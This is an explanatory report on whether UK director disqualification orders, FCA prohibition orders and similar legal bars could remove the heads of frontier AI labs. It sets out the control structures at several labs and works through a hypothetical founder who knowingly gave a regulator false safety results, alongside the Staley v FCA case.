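# Barring individuals from leading frontier AI labs: director disqualification and industry bans

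## What a personal bar is and who runs a frontier AI lab

A personal bar is a legal order, or a binding promise that takes the place of one, that forbids a named person from holding certain posts or doing certain work. Courts and regulators already use bars in many fields. A British court can ban someone who ran a company badly from running another. Financial regulators can ban a dishonest banker from banking, and medical regulators can remove a doctor from the medical register. The barred person keeps their liberty and property, and their former employer continues to operate under someone else.

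Legislators wrote none of these powers with artificial intelligence in mind, and it is unclear whether the powers would work against the head of a frontier AI lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, "lab" for short). The question matters in practice because very few companies do this work and a small number of people direct them.

### What a bar does that other penalties do not

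When the head of a company does something seriously wrong, a fine leaves that person in the job. If the company pays, its shareholders bear the cost. A founder worth several billion dollars can afford to pay almost any fine personally.

Prison does remove the person from the company, but it also removes them from everything else, and it requires a criminal conviction, with its high standard of proof. After release, an executive may go straight back to the old job unless another order is in force. Revoking the company's licence is possible only if the company needed one, and it stops the work of staff who did nothing wrong and cuts off customers. A regulator whose only serious sanction is closure will often hesitate to use it on a company that many people depend on.

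A bar is narrower than any of these because it removes one person from one kind of role and lets the company keep operating. It is meant mainly to prevent future harm, on the reasoning that someone who has used a certain kind of authority badly should not have it again, at least for a while.

That reasoning assumes that the trouble lies in the person and that the role gives the person the power to do harm. Both assumptions can fail. If the trouble lies in pressure from investors and rivals, a successor under the same pressure may behave the same way. The second assumption is nearly true for a hospital doctor, since a surgeon cannot operate without a theatre. It is much less clearly true for the founder of a technology company, and most of the difficulty with barring AI leaders comes from this.

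Anyone who drafts a bar has to settle six matters, the first of which is what conduct triggers it. UK disqualification orders and US officer-and-director bars generally rest on a finding of unfitness, though the legal test differs between the two countries. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds people in finance to a broader "fit and proper" standard, which covers competence and financial soundness as well as honesty. The choice matters for AI because a trigger that requires dishonesty would not cover a leader who sincerely but recklessly underrates a danger.

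A court or a regulator can impose a bar. A court hearing gives the accused person the most protection but usually takes the longest. A regulator can act faster, and the person can appeal afterwards. Sometimes the person settles the case by promising not to hold the barred role, as with the UK's disqualification undertaking, which has the same effect as a court order.

A bar can forbid holding a title or doing a kind of work. Someone barred from being a director may still be able to work as a lab's chief scientist, who may have more say over a dangerous training run than most of the board. An industry bar avoids this problem by covering work in one industry or activity regardless of the person's title, but it requires a definition of that activity.

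A related issue is the perimeter, meaning the set of companies or activities to which the bar applies. If it is too narrow, a barred person can easily avoid it, for example by moving from a listed company to a private one, but a perimeter that is too wide keeps people out of work in which they threaten nobody.

Bars also differ in how long they last and what happens if someone breaches them. A bar may run for a fixed number of years or until the person persuades someone to lift it. Because AI moves so fast, even a short bar might outlast several generations of models and could deprive a leader of most of their influence. The consequences of breach can range from a further civil penalty to a criminal conviction, but even a severe penalty does little if nobody checks for breaches.

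### Holding office and having control

Office is the easier idea because a director or chief executive holds a post with a legal description, and other people can look up who holds it. *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's page on its own governance, gives the standard account of how these posts relate. The board of directors oversees the corporation and selects the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage the employees.

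Control is the power to decide what a company does, with or without a formal position in it. The most obvious source of control is votes. Shareholders elect the directors and the directors choose the chief executive, so a person with most of the votes can determine who runs the company. Some founders do not need a majority, because the company's charter gives their class of shares the right to appoint directors.

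Contracts can also give a founder power over the company. The founder might own a separate business that leases it data centres, or hold a veto under an agreement with investors. Staff loyalty can matter as much, though it is harder to see in any document. If the leading researchers would rather resign than work under a replacement, the directors will find it hard to remove the founder.

UK company law partly recognises that someone can control a company without being appointed as a director. A person who acts as a director without an appointment is a de facto director, and a person whose directions or instructions the appointed directors are accustomed to follow is a shadow director. Neither category obviously covers a large shareholder who only votes.

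### Who leads and who controls the main labs

Five groups matter most for the comparison, and they divide office and control in quite different ways.

Google DeepMind, on paper the simplest case, is a unit of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and Demis Hassabis is its chief executive. He does not control it in the sense just described, because he answers to Alphabet's management and board. Alphabet has more than one class of share, and its co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes between them, although both gave up their executive posts in 2019. A bar on Hassabis would therefore remove the lab's leader without changing who controls it, and a bar on executive office would not have affected Page and Brin's voting control.

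Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman of Meta, a listed company. Sen, Kerber and McGee, reporting on share structures in technology and media, gave Meta as an example of a founder-led company that handed control to its chief executive.

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since the company completed its reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the operating company's directors, so formal control does not depend on Altman's own shares. OpenAI is the only one of the five not yet on the stock market. By June 2026 it had submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but had not settled on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Two months later its finance chief, Sarah Friar,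 told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the SEC in October before selling shares to the public.

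Neither of them controls the company alone. A limited liability company formed by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a single Class T share, which allows it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' votes therefore decide only the remaining board seats. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, citing the news site The Information, put Dario Amodei's ownership stake at only about 2%.

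Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. So even if a bar somehow forced one founder out of that company, six would remain and the 50.1% would stay intact.

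It is less certain how much the trust could do about a troublesome executive. The trust has considerable power because it chooses most of the people who choose the chief executive. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own share class, Class E, which votes on certain limited matters. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

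SpaceX is on the list of AI labs because it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, effective 2 February 2026. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He also owns most of the Class B shares, whose holders elect a majority of the board. Class B shares have ten votes each, while Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, have one.

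SpaceX went public in June and trades on Nasdaq. Based on the share counts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September, Class B made up about 39% of the shares in mid-October and carried about 87% of the votes. Musk's own portion is somewhat smaller. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials who oversee large American public pension funds, projected that he would hold roughly 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity.

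The rule on dismissal troubled the pension officials most. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes the company's filing, under which Musk can lose his board seat, the chairmanship and the post of chief executive only if holders of most of the Class B votes approve. Musk holds those votes, so nobody inside the company can dismiss him against his will. The officials called this more restrictive than the arrangements at Meta or Alphabet.

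This can be read as an argument for personal bars, because when shareholders and directors cannot remove a chief executive, an outside legal order is almost the only thing that can. But an order that only barred Musk from office might achieve little, because his votes would still elect most of the board that picked his successor. SpaceX's charter also explicitly leaves Musk free to take for himself any business opportunity presented to the company, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026). A founder with that freedom could take a new project to another company without breaching any duty to the first.

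The AI work may also move to another company. xAI has already become part of SpaceX, and SpaceX disclosed in its quarterly report that it was evaluating a combination with the car maker Tesla. An order that named one company would need rewriting after each merger.

Both SpaceX and Anthropic are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts a company from some of the exchange's governance requirements. A listed lab must follow the SEC's reporting rules, but its outside shareholders may still have little power over its leaders.

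### The example lab

Each legal power can be applied to the same invented example. The lab is a Delaware company with a UK subsidiary, and it is preparing to list on a stock market. Its founder is chief executive and holds 11% of the shares, with ten votes each, which gives the founder about 55% of the votes if every other share has one. A regulator then finds that the founder knowingly gave it false safety test results.

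The lab resembles real companies. It is incorporated where Anthropic is, its ten-vote shares are similar to SpaceX's, and its pending listing puts it at roughly the same stage as OpenAI. The founder has a modest economic stake but nearly complete control, at least over matters that a simple majority decides.

The example is deliberately a clear case of misconduct. The founder knew that the results were false and gave them to an official body whose job was to rely on them. Safety regulation is unlikely to produce a much stronger case for removing someone. If existing powers cannot reach this founder, they are unlikely to reach one whose fault was bad judgement about a risk that experts dispute. However, the example leaves open whether there was an insolvency or a link to financial services, and whether the same false results went to investors. These omissions will matter because bars developed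 around those issues.

Three existing powers are the main candidates for barring someone from leading a frontier AI lab. A UK court can make a disqualification order, which bars a person from being a director or taking part in managing a company without the court's permission. The FCA can make a prohibition order, which bars a person from performing some or all functions connected with regulated financial activities. In the United States, the SEC can seek or make an officer-and-director bar, which stops a person from serving as an officer or director of a company that must report to it.

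Each of these bars, if it applied, would restrict the founder of the example lab in some way. Would any of them stop the founder from leading AI development, at this lab or another, with or without a formal title?

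## UK director disqualification orders

The UK disqualification order has the widest wording of the three powers. It comes from the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland and covers companies in every industry. But officials use the Act overwhelmingly against directors of failed companies, which is the main reason to doubt that they would use it against the founder of a solvent, well-funded lab.

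### What an order forbids

The prohibition in section 1 is the same whatever the person did. While the order lasts, the person may not, without a court's permission, be a director of a company, act as receiver of a company's property, or be involved, "directly or indirectly", in promoting, forming or managing a company. The order also bars the person from working as an insolvency practitioner, and a court cannot give permission for this work.

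For a lab, the ban on taking part in management matters more than the ban on being a director, because a founder could resign a board seat and keep doing the same work. The courts have read the management ban broadly. In R v Campbell, a disqualified man worked as a management consultant and advised a company on its finances and restructuring. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction in 1983, under an earlier statute with very similar wording, even though he held no office in the company. A consultancy contract therefore gives no protection if the work amounts to helping to run the company. The 1986 Act exempts professional advisers from its definition of a shadow director, but section 1 contains no such exemption.

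It is unclear whether leading research would count as management, because the Act does not define the term. An Australian case, Commissioner for Corporate Affairs v Bracht (1989), offers a useful test, though it does not bind British courts. The judge took management to mean making policy or decisions that affect all or a large part of the company enough to matter for its finances or how it conducts its affairs.

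On that test, the chief scientist of a frontier lab is very probably a manager. Whoever decides which model to train next commits a large share of the company's money and computing power, and largely determines what it can sell a year later. A researcher who runs experiments to a plan that others set and fund is probably not a manager. The question is harder if a barred founder returns as a "scientific adviser" who attends the weekly research meeting but never signs anything. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the advice was really direction. The best-known cases concern finance and commercial decisions, so they would help only a little.

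An order does not restrict AI work as such, so a disqualified founder could lawfully write code, publish papers or join someone else's research team in a junior role. A judge also cannot add a term that forbids supervising large training runs, because section 1 fixes what every order prohibits.

### The grounds for an order

A court can make a disqualification order only on a ground listed in the Act. Several grounds have little to do with AI, such as repeated failure to file company documents or promoting tax avoidance schemes, but five are more relevant.

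Section 2 applies when someone is convicted of an indictable offence (one serious enough for a Crown Court trial) in connection with the promotion, formation or management of a company. Courts accept a fairly loose connection. In R v Goodman (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the disqualification of a company chairman who had sold his shares on inside information, even though selling one's own shares is not really an act of management. The offence can involve an overseas company.

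Section 5A, which Parliament added in 2015, does the same for convictions outside Great Britain. The foreign offence must have a similar connection with a company and correspond to an indictable offence in England and Wales or in Scotland.

Section 6 is the usual route. Under it, the court must disqualify a director of a company that has become insolvent, or has been dissolved without becoming insolvent, if the director's conduct makes them unfit to be concerned in the management of a company. A company counts as insolvent if it goes into liquidation without enough assets to pay its debts and the costs of winding up, if it enters administration, or if a lender's administrative receiver takes it over.

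Under section 8, the Secretary of State, a minister acting through the Insolvency Service, can apply for a disqualification order against any director or shadow director if it seems expedient in the public interest. The High Court then decides whether that person's conduct in relation to the company makes them unfit. The order does not require a conviction or a failed company.

Under section 9A, the court must disqualify a director if the company broke competition law and the director's conduct makes them unfit. Since 1 January 2025, the relevant breaches have included failing to follow conduct requirements imposed on firms with "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides which firms have that status. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms, but it left Google's Gemini assistant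 outside the search designation.

Section 9A can therefore already affect the parent of one frontier lab, but only over its treatment of rivals and customers in those markets. A false safety report would count as a breach only if a conduct requirement covered it. The court must consider whether the director contributed to the breach, suspected it and did nothing, or did not know of it but ought to have known. A safety law with the same standard of fault would make it much harder for a chief executive to plead ignorance of what the testing team had found.

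| Section | Who can apply | Is an order compulsory once the ground is proved? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (conviction) | The convicting court can act itself; the Secretary of State, the official receiver, a liquidator, or any shareholder or creditor can apply to another court | No | Up to 15 years, or 5 in a magistrates' court |
| 5A (foreign conviction) | Secretary of State | No | Up to 15 years |
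| 6 (insolvent or dissolved company) | Secretary of State, or the official receiver at the minister's direction | Yes | 2 to 15 years |
| 8 (public interest) | Secretary of State | No | Up to 15 years |
| 9A (competition) | CMA or certain other regulators, including the FCA | Yes | Up to 15 years |

People often describe the range as 2 to 15 years, but of these five grounds only section 6 has the two-year minimum.

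### How courts judge unfitness and choose a period

Schedule 1 to the 1986 Act lists what a court must consider when it judges unfitness under sections 6 and 8. In every such case, the court considers how far the person was responsible for a company's material breach of "any applicable legislative or other requirement", how far they were responsible for an insolvency, and how often such conduct happened. It also considers the loss or harm that the conduct caused or could have caused. For directors, the court must also consider breaches of their duties to the company. Competition cases under section 9A have their own test, and the court must ignore Schedule 1 when applying it.

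Potential harm is the most useful item on the list for AI cases, because the government would not have to wait for an accident. It could argue that a founder who hid a dangerous test result put the public at risk of serious harm, even if the model never hurt anyone. The minister can also amend the list by an order that both Houses of Parliament approve, so misleading a safety regulator could become a listed factor without a new Act.

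A director can be unfit without being dishonest. After Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading brought down Barings bank in 1995, the courts disqualified senior executives for incompetence in failing to supervise him. The Act could therefore in principle apply to a lab leader who sincerely but recklessly underrated a danger. A judge would find that case much harder, though, because experts may still disagree about whether the lab's model was dangerous at all, whereas Barings' collapse had made the harm from poor supervision obvious.

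Courts decide the length of an order by following Re Sevenoaks Stationers (Retail) Ltd, a 1990 Court of Appeal case. The court cut the disqualification of a chartered accountant who had run five failed companies from seven years to five. The UK government's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms Consultation* (2026) summarises the court's three brackets: two to five years for relatively less serious cases, five to ten years for serious ones, and more than ten years for particularly serious ones, such as those involving a director who has been disqualified before.

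Some people receive the maximum 15-year ban, including John Irvin, who ran a scheme aimed at companies in financial distress and received more than £1.1 million from the two companies behind it (Insolvency Service, *Maximum 15-year director ban for businessman behind Atherton insolvency scheme*, 2026).

### Undertakings and permission to act

Most disqualified directors never have a trial. Since 2001 the Secretary of State has been able to accept a disqualification undertaking from a director in place of a court order, and the UK government says undertakings make up about 80% of all disqualifications. Directors have an incentive to sign because the period is often shorter than a court would impose, and those who sign before proceedings begin do not normally have to pay the government's costs.

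Undertakings are also much quicker. In 2024/25, undertakings signed before proceedings came an average of 22 months after the company's insolvency, compared with 37 months for court orders. But according to the consultation paper, directors with liability insurance, who typically run large companies, worry less about costs. A lab founder would probably have such insurance, a fortune and a great deal to lose, and so would be more likely than most directors to fight disqualification.

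The Act contains no general power to suspend a director while a case is pending. If a contested case against a lab founder took close to 37 months, the founder could oversee several more generations of models before the order began.

A disqualified person can apply under section 17 for permission to act, usually for a particular company. The Secretary of State must normally appear at the hearing and draw the court's attention to anything relevant. Judges generally weigh the company's need for the applicant against the protection of the public, and may attach conditions, such as an independent director on the board.

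This could matter a good deal for a frontier lab, whose founder would argue that investors, staff and customers all depend on them. The founder might well be right, but that dependence would also make their misconduct more damaging, which would put the court in an awkward position. A judge could impose conditions, perhaps letting the founder direct research while someone independent handled safety reporting, which would be closer to supervising the founder than removing them.

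### What happens to someone who breaches an order

Breaching an order or undertaking is a crime under section 13, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

Section 15 adds civil liability by making a disqualified person who takes part in managing a company personally responsible for the debts it incurs during that time. The same applies to anyone else in its management who acts on instructions from a person they know to be disqualified, unless the court has given permission. Once a manager has followed such instructions, the court presumes that the manager remained willing to do so unless the manager shows otherwise.

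In theory, this rule could make individuals liable for billions of pounds, because a lab's contracts for chips and data centres can be that large. It would threaten both the founder and a replacement chief executive who kept taking orders from the founder. But creditors of a solvent lab can collect from the lab, and they have little reason to pursue anyone personally unless it stops paying. Until then, the criminal penalty is the more serious deterrent.

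### Who gets disqualified

The Insolvency Service (2026) recorded 1,153 disqualifications in Great Britain in its *Enforcement outcomes 2025-26*, with a mean length of 8.1 years. Section 6 accounted for 1,044, or about 91%. The other 109 fell under sections 2 and 8, for which the agency does not publish separate figures. The total excludes competition cases, and the agency may still revise it.

The pattern continued into the next financial year. *Enforcement outcomes 2026-27* (Insolvency Service, 2026) reports 102 disqualifications for April 2026, 92 of them under section 6.

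Abuse of pandemic loans and grants explains much of this. Of the 1,044 section 6 cases in 2025/26, 773 included an allegation that the director had abused a Covid-19 support scheme. *Covid support abuse behind more than half of 3,280 director bans* (Ingham, 2026) reports the same pattern in disqualifications since 2023. The average length may fall once these cases run out, since disqualifications in Covid cases averaged 9.4 years.

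Failed companies dominate disqualification cases because insolvency triggers a mandatory report to the government. The liquidator or administrator must report on the conduct of everyone who was a director in the three years before the insolvency, normally within three months. No such report is required for a solvent company, so investigators rely on complaints or on findings passed on by other public bodies. At the end of March 2026, the Insolvency Service had 1,177 company cases under investigation for possible disqualification. It was also looking into 59 live companies under a separate power to investigate a company's affairs.

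The figures do not record company size, so they do not directly measure how often the leaders of large firms avoid disqualification. According to the UK government, research commissioned or carried out by the Insolvency Service found a consistent perception that prominent people from large companies avoid disqualification while directors of small and medium-sized ones do not. This perception may be wrong, but it is what one would expect from the process, since large companies fail less often and their directors can afford to contest a case.

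Officials therefore have little routine experience of using the Act against the head of a rich, solvent company, though this does not prove that section 8 would fail against a lab. The agency's immediate priority, according to its chief executive, Duncan Beach, is "abusive phoenixing", which means abandoning a company with its debts and carrying on the same business through a new one (Ingham, 2026, *Insolvency Service puts phoenixing directors at top of new strategy*). Beach is assigning 50 new investigators to the work. The agency's strategy for 2026 to 2031 also promises wider use of its powers against misconduct in live companies, which might in time give officials more of the experience they would need for a case against a lab.

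### The 2026 proposals

In March 2026 the government opened a consultation on eleven changes to this system. The one most relevant to AI would fill a gap in section 8. The Act gives investigators no specific power to demand information from the directors of a solvent company before starting disqualification proceedings. They can make confidential inquiries into a live company under the Companies Act 1985, but those inquiries cover the company, not each director's conduct. If another regulator's file does not show who was responsible, the case may go no further. The proposal would let investigators require documents and information from any person, as they already can after an insolvency.

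Another proposal would let the Secretary of State, rather than the courts, disqualify directors, who could appeal to a tribunal. The disqualification would start 42 days after notice or, if the director appealed, once the tribunal confirmed the decision. A well-advised founder would appeal, so the gain in speed would depend on how quickly the tribunal worked.

The government also suggested compulsory five-year disqualification for directors of a company that a court winds up in the public interest. This seems to have little use against a lab, because the government would have to close the company to remove its leader.

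The government proposed three-year restrictions, instead of disqualification, for directors who have been careless or incompetent. A restricted director could not be a company's only director or the only signatory on its bank account, and would have to make sure the company followed its industry's regulations. A director who breached the restrictions could be disqualified. If Parliament created binding safety rules for AI, the restrictions would be a mild way to supervise a leader who had neglected those rules. They would not suit the founder of the example lab, who acted knowingly.

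Early reactions were mixed. Latham & Watkins' *UK government consults on shake up to corporate civil enforcement regime* (2026) warns that restrictions could apply to many directors who would otherwise have faced no disqualification. IPA's *Consultation* (2026), a response from a professional body for insolvency practitioners, broadly supports the intent of the structural reforms but asks the government to avoid vague legal terms. The consultation closed on 17 June, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of a published government response, so the existing law still applies.

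### Applying the Act to the example lab

The founder of the example lab knowingly gave a regulator false safety test results, but the lab is solvent, so a court cannot currently disqualify the founder under section 6. Heavy losses alone would not change this, because a company can lose billions a year and remain solvent as long as investors keep funding it.

That could change if the UK subsidiary later became insolvent or was dissolved. In an insolvency, the founder's earlier conduct as its director would still count, even if the founder had already left its board. If the lab closed and dissolved the subsidiary, section 6 would apply even if every creditor had been paid, and the Secretary of State would normally have three years from the dissolution to bring a case. Disqualifications involving dissolved companies are rare, accounting for only 3 of the 1,044 made under section 6 in 2025/26.

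Section 2 would require a conviction in Great Britain, so the regulator's finding would not be enough. If an Act of Parliament required the lab to file the report, a knowingly false statement in it could be an offence under section 5 of the Perjury Act 1911, which is indictable. Prosecutors could also consider fraud by false representation, but they would have to prove that the founder was dishonest and meant to make a financial gain or expose someone else to a financial loss. They might be able to prove this if the founder lied to keep a profitable model on sale, but might not if the motive was to avoid embarrassment.

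A conviction would be harder to obtain if the submission was voluntary, as with a test that the lab had agreed to share. If the founder were convicted, the link to the company's management should be easy to show, because the founder was reporting on the company's product as its chief executive. The criminal court could then disqualify the founder at sentencing, without a separate case.

Section 5A could be used if the regulator and the trial were American. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime in the United States. If the founder were convicted, the Secretary of State could ask the High Court for an order, but would have to show that the American offence corresponded to an indictable one in Britain. The American offence is broad and has no exact British equivalent, so the lawyers would probably argue over what the founder said and why. A civil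 settlement with an American regulator would not be enough.

Section 8 is the most promising route because it needs no conviction. The regulator would send its evidence to the Insolvency Service. Since 2015 the Secretary of State has been able to rely on information from any source in a section 8 case. The Insolvency Service already acts on referrals about illegal working, underpayment of the minimum wage and unlawful marketing calls or messages, and a referral about false safety results would differ only in its subject.

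The Secretary of State would then have to decide that an application was in the public interest. This is a political judgement as well as a legal one, and a government that wanted the lab to keep investing in Britain might hesitate to apply.

The main difficulty in court would be connecting the founder to a company that the Act covers. The case is strong if the founder sits on the board of the UK subsidiary and the false results concerned its work, because the founder exposed the public to potential harm and, if the duty to report was binding, caused a material breach of a requirement. If the founder sits only on the board of the Delaware parent, the Secretary of State would have to show either that the founder was a de facto or shadow director of the subsidiary or that a British court could wind up the Delaware company. Misconduct at an overseas company can strengthen a section 8 case, but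 the case still requires misconduct in relation to a company within the Act.

If the case succeeded, the Sevenoaks brackets suggest a disqualification of five to ten years. The founder lied to an official body, which is serious, but this would be a first disqualification. A judge who thought the potential harm was catastrophic could impose a longer period, though earlier cases give little guidance on that point.

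The order would remove the founder from the UK subsidiary's board and make it a crime for the founder to help run that company from outside. The founder would keep their shares, which carry 55% of the votes in the Delaware parent.

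## FCA prohibition orders in UK finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can issue a prohibition order without going to court first. The order can bar someone from any kind of work in regulated finance, from chief executive to junior adviser, whereas a disqualification order applies in every industry but covers only the running of companies. In July 2025 the FCA banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, from senior roles in finance because he had approved a letter that misled the FCA. His conduct was close to that of the example lab's founder.

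### What an order can forbid

Under section 56 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA may make a prohibition order against anyone it judges not to be "fit and proper" for work connected with a regulated activity, such as taking deposits or advising on investments. Firms need authorisation for these activities unless an exemption applies. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has a similar power over the firms it authorises.

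The FCA can bar a person from one function, all functions of a certain description or every function, in one regulated activity or in all of them. Daniel Leon Williams, who had pleaded guilty to seven counts of fraud, received the widest kind of order in March 2026, according to FX News Group's *FCA bans Daniel Leon Williams* (2026). Staley's order covers only senior management and "significant influence" functions, so it would not stop him from taking a junior job at a bank.

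This flexibility would be useful in AI. The FCA sets the terms of each prohibition itself, whereas every disqualification order has the same fixed terms. An AI regulator with the same freedom could bar a person from the specific work it did not trust them to do, whatever their job title.

Section 56 sets no time limit, so a prohibition order lasts until the banned person applies to have it varied or revoked and the FCA agrees. If the FCA refuses, the person can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, the specialist court that hears disputes with the FCA. A director's disqualification, by contrast, ends automatically after 15 years at most. An indefinite ban would spare an AI regulator from guessing how many generations of models a fixed term would span, but it would make the banned person's career depend heavily on the regulator's later judgement.

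A banned person who performs a forbidden function, or agrees to, commits an offence unless they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid it. The maximum penalty is a "level 5" fine, which has been unlimited in England and Wales since 2015. The offence carries no prison term, whereas breach of a disqualification order carries up to two years.

Employers do most of the enforcing. Authorised firms must take reasonable care not to let a banned person perform a prohibited function for them. The FCA lists its bans on a public register, so firms can easily check a name, and a bank that failed to do so would risk its own authorisation. The fine might not deter a very rich person, but they would still struggle to find a bank willing to hire them.

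### The fit and proper test

When deciding whether to prohibit someone, the FCA looks mainly at their honesty, integrity and reputation, their competence and capability, and their financial soundness. The Upper Tribunal's judgment in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) sets out this test. The FCA also considers what rules the person broke, what job they held, their disciplinary record, and the risk they pose to consumers and to confidence in the financial system.

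A person can lack integrity without being dishonest, for example by acting recklessly. The Tribunal follows its 2023 decision in Seiler, under which people are reckless if they knowingly take a risk that is unreasonable to take in the circumstances as they understand them. Someone who never notices the risk is not reckless, even if others would have noticed it.

A lab leader who knew that a model might help people make weapons, and released it anyway without good reason, could therefore fail on integrity. If the leader sincerely thought the danger was negligible, the regulator would have to argue incompetence instead, and would probably succeed only if the leader had ignored something definite, such as a failed test that the regulator had required.

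The conduct also has to be relevant to the person's work in finance. In Frensham v FCA (2021), the FCA tried to ban a financial adviser because of a serious criminal conviction unconnected with his work. According to Linklaters' *Non financial misconduct clarity from the Upper Tribunal*, the FCA offered only "bare assertions" that the crime was relevant to consumer protection or the integrity of the financial system. The Tribunal still upheld the ban, partly because the adviser had failed to tell the regulator about his arrest and bail. A regulator may find it easier to ban someone for concealing a problem than for the underlying conduct.

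### From investigation to ban

Under the Act's provisions headed *Prohibition orders*, the FCA must give the person a warning notice before it makes an order, and the person can refer the decision to the Upper Tribunal. Staley's case went through every stage of this process.

| Stage | What happens | Staley's case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The FCA collects documents, interviews the person and may discuss a settlement | Opened December 2019; preliminary findings October 2021 |
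| Warning notice | The FCA proposes a ban, and the person can respond | November 2022 |
| Decision notice | An FCA committee decides | May 2023 |
| Upper Tribunal | A judge and two other members rehear the evidence | Referred June 2023; heard March and April 2025; decided June 2025 |
| Final notice | The ban takes effect | July 2025 |

The process took five years and seven months, which is long but not extraordinary. Investigations that the FCA closed in 2023/24 took 42 months on average, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025). The FCA has become faster in some cases. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten of its operations produced a public outcome within 16 months, according to its *Enforcement data*. But of the 26 regulatory operations it closed in 2025/26, 11 had lasted more than five years.

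Staley left Barclays long before the ban began. The FCA sent its preliminary findings on 29 October 2021, and within days he and the bank agreed that he would step down. A bank's board has strong reasons to part with a chief executive its regulator no longer trusts. The example lab's board would have fewer reasons to do so, since the lab needs no licence and the founder has enough votes to replace any director who objected.

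In urgent cases the FCA can restrict a senior manager's approval immediately and hear objections afterwards. This power is quicker than any in the 1986 Act, but the FCA did not use it against any senior manager in 2024/25 or 2025/26.

The Tribunal can set a fine itself, but if it thinks a ban is unreasonable, it can only send the decision back to the FCA to reconsider. It lets the ban stand if the decision was reasonably open to the FCA on the facts the Tribunal found.

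Recent rulings have tended to reduce fines but leave bans in place. In Fenech v FCA, the Tribunal upheld bans on a pension transfer specialist and the head of her firm but cut their fines sharply, partly because of delay, according to Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *FCA successfully appeals Upper Tribunal decision in Markou v Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) describes a similar result in the Court of Appeal, which supported a ban from every function but directed the FCA to reduce the fine to £10,000. A founder trying to overturn a ban under a similar AI law would have to win on the facts, because judges would be reluctant to replace the regulator's view of the risk with their own.

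### Staley v FCA

In August 2019, newspapers were reporting links between Staley and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in prison that month. Jonathan Davidson, an FCA director, called Nigel Higgins, the chairman of Barclays, to ask how the bank had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in the relationship. Barclays replied in a letter on 8 October that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before" he joined the bank in 2015.

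The bank's general counsel, Bob Hoyt, sent Staley a draft of the letter, which Staley had not written, and asked him to confirm that the wording was fair and accurate. Staley said he was comfortable with it. The FCA accepted the bank's answer and made no further inquiries.

The truth emerged because JPMorgan Chase, where Staley had worked for more than 30 years, had kept the emails. In November 2019 the bank told the FCA that it had found relevant documents, and the FCA then used its legal powers to obtain more than 1,200 emails. Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). He had also kept Epstein informed about his confidential talks with Barclays, and the two were in touch within days of the bank's announcement of his appointment.

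The FCA's whole case against Staley was that he had let the bank mislead its regulator. It did not allege that he took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them.

Staley argued that the FCA had asked only whether he had known of Epstein's crimes, and that the letter answered this correctly. He pointed out that other people had drafted the letter and that a senior lawyer had thought it adequate. He also maintained that he and Epstein had been close only professionally.

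The Upper Tribunal rejected all of this. Higgins and Hoyt could only repeat what Staley told them, and he had played down the relationship. The judges called the distinction between professional and personal closeness "fallacious". Staley accepted under cross-examination that he "misspoke" when he denied a close relationship. The judges found that he knew both statements were inaccurate and that the risk of misleading the FCA was obvious to him. They concluded that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, and had broken the FCA's rules on openness and disclosure.

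The FCA had accused Staley of recklessness, not dishonesty, so it did not have to prove that he meant to deceive anyone. It had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. Being able to allege recklessness and prove it to that standard would help an AI regulator whose evidence was mainly emails and test logs.

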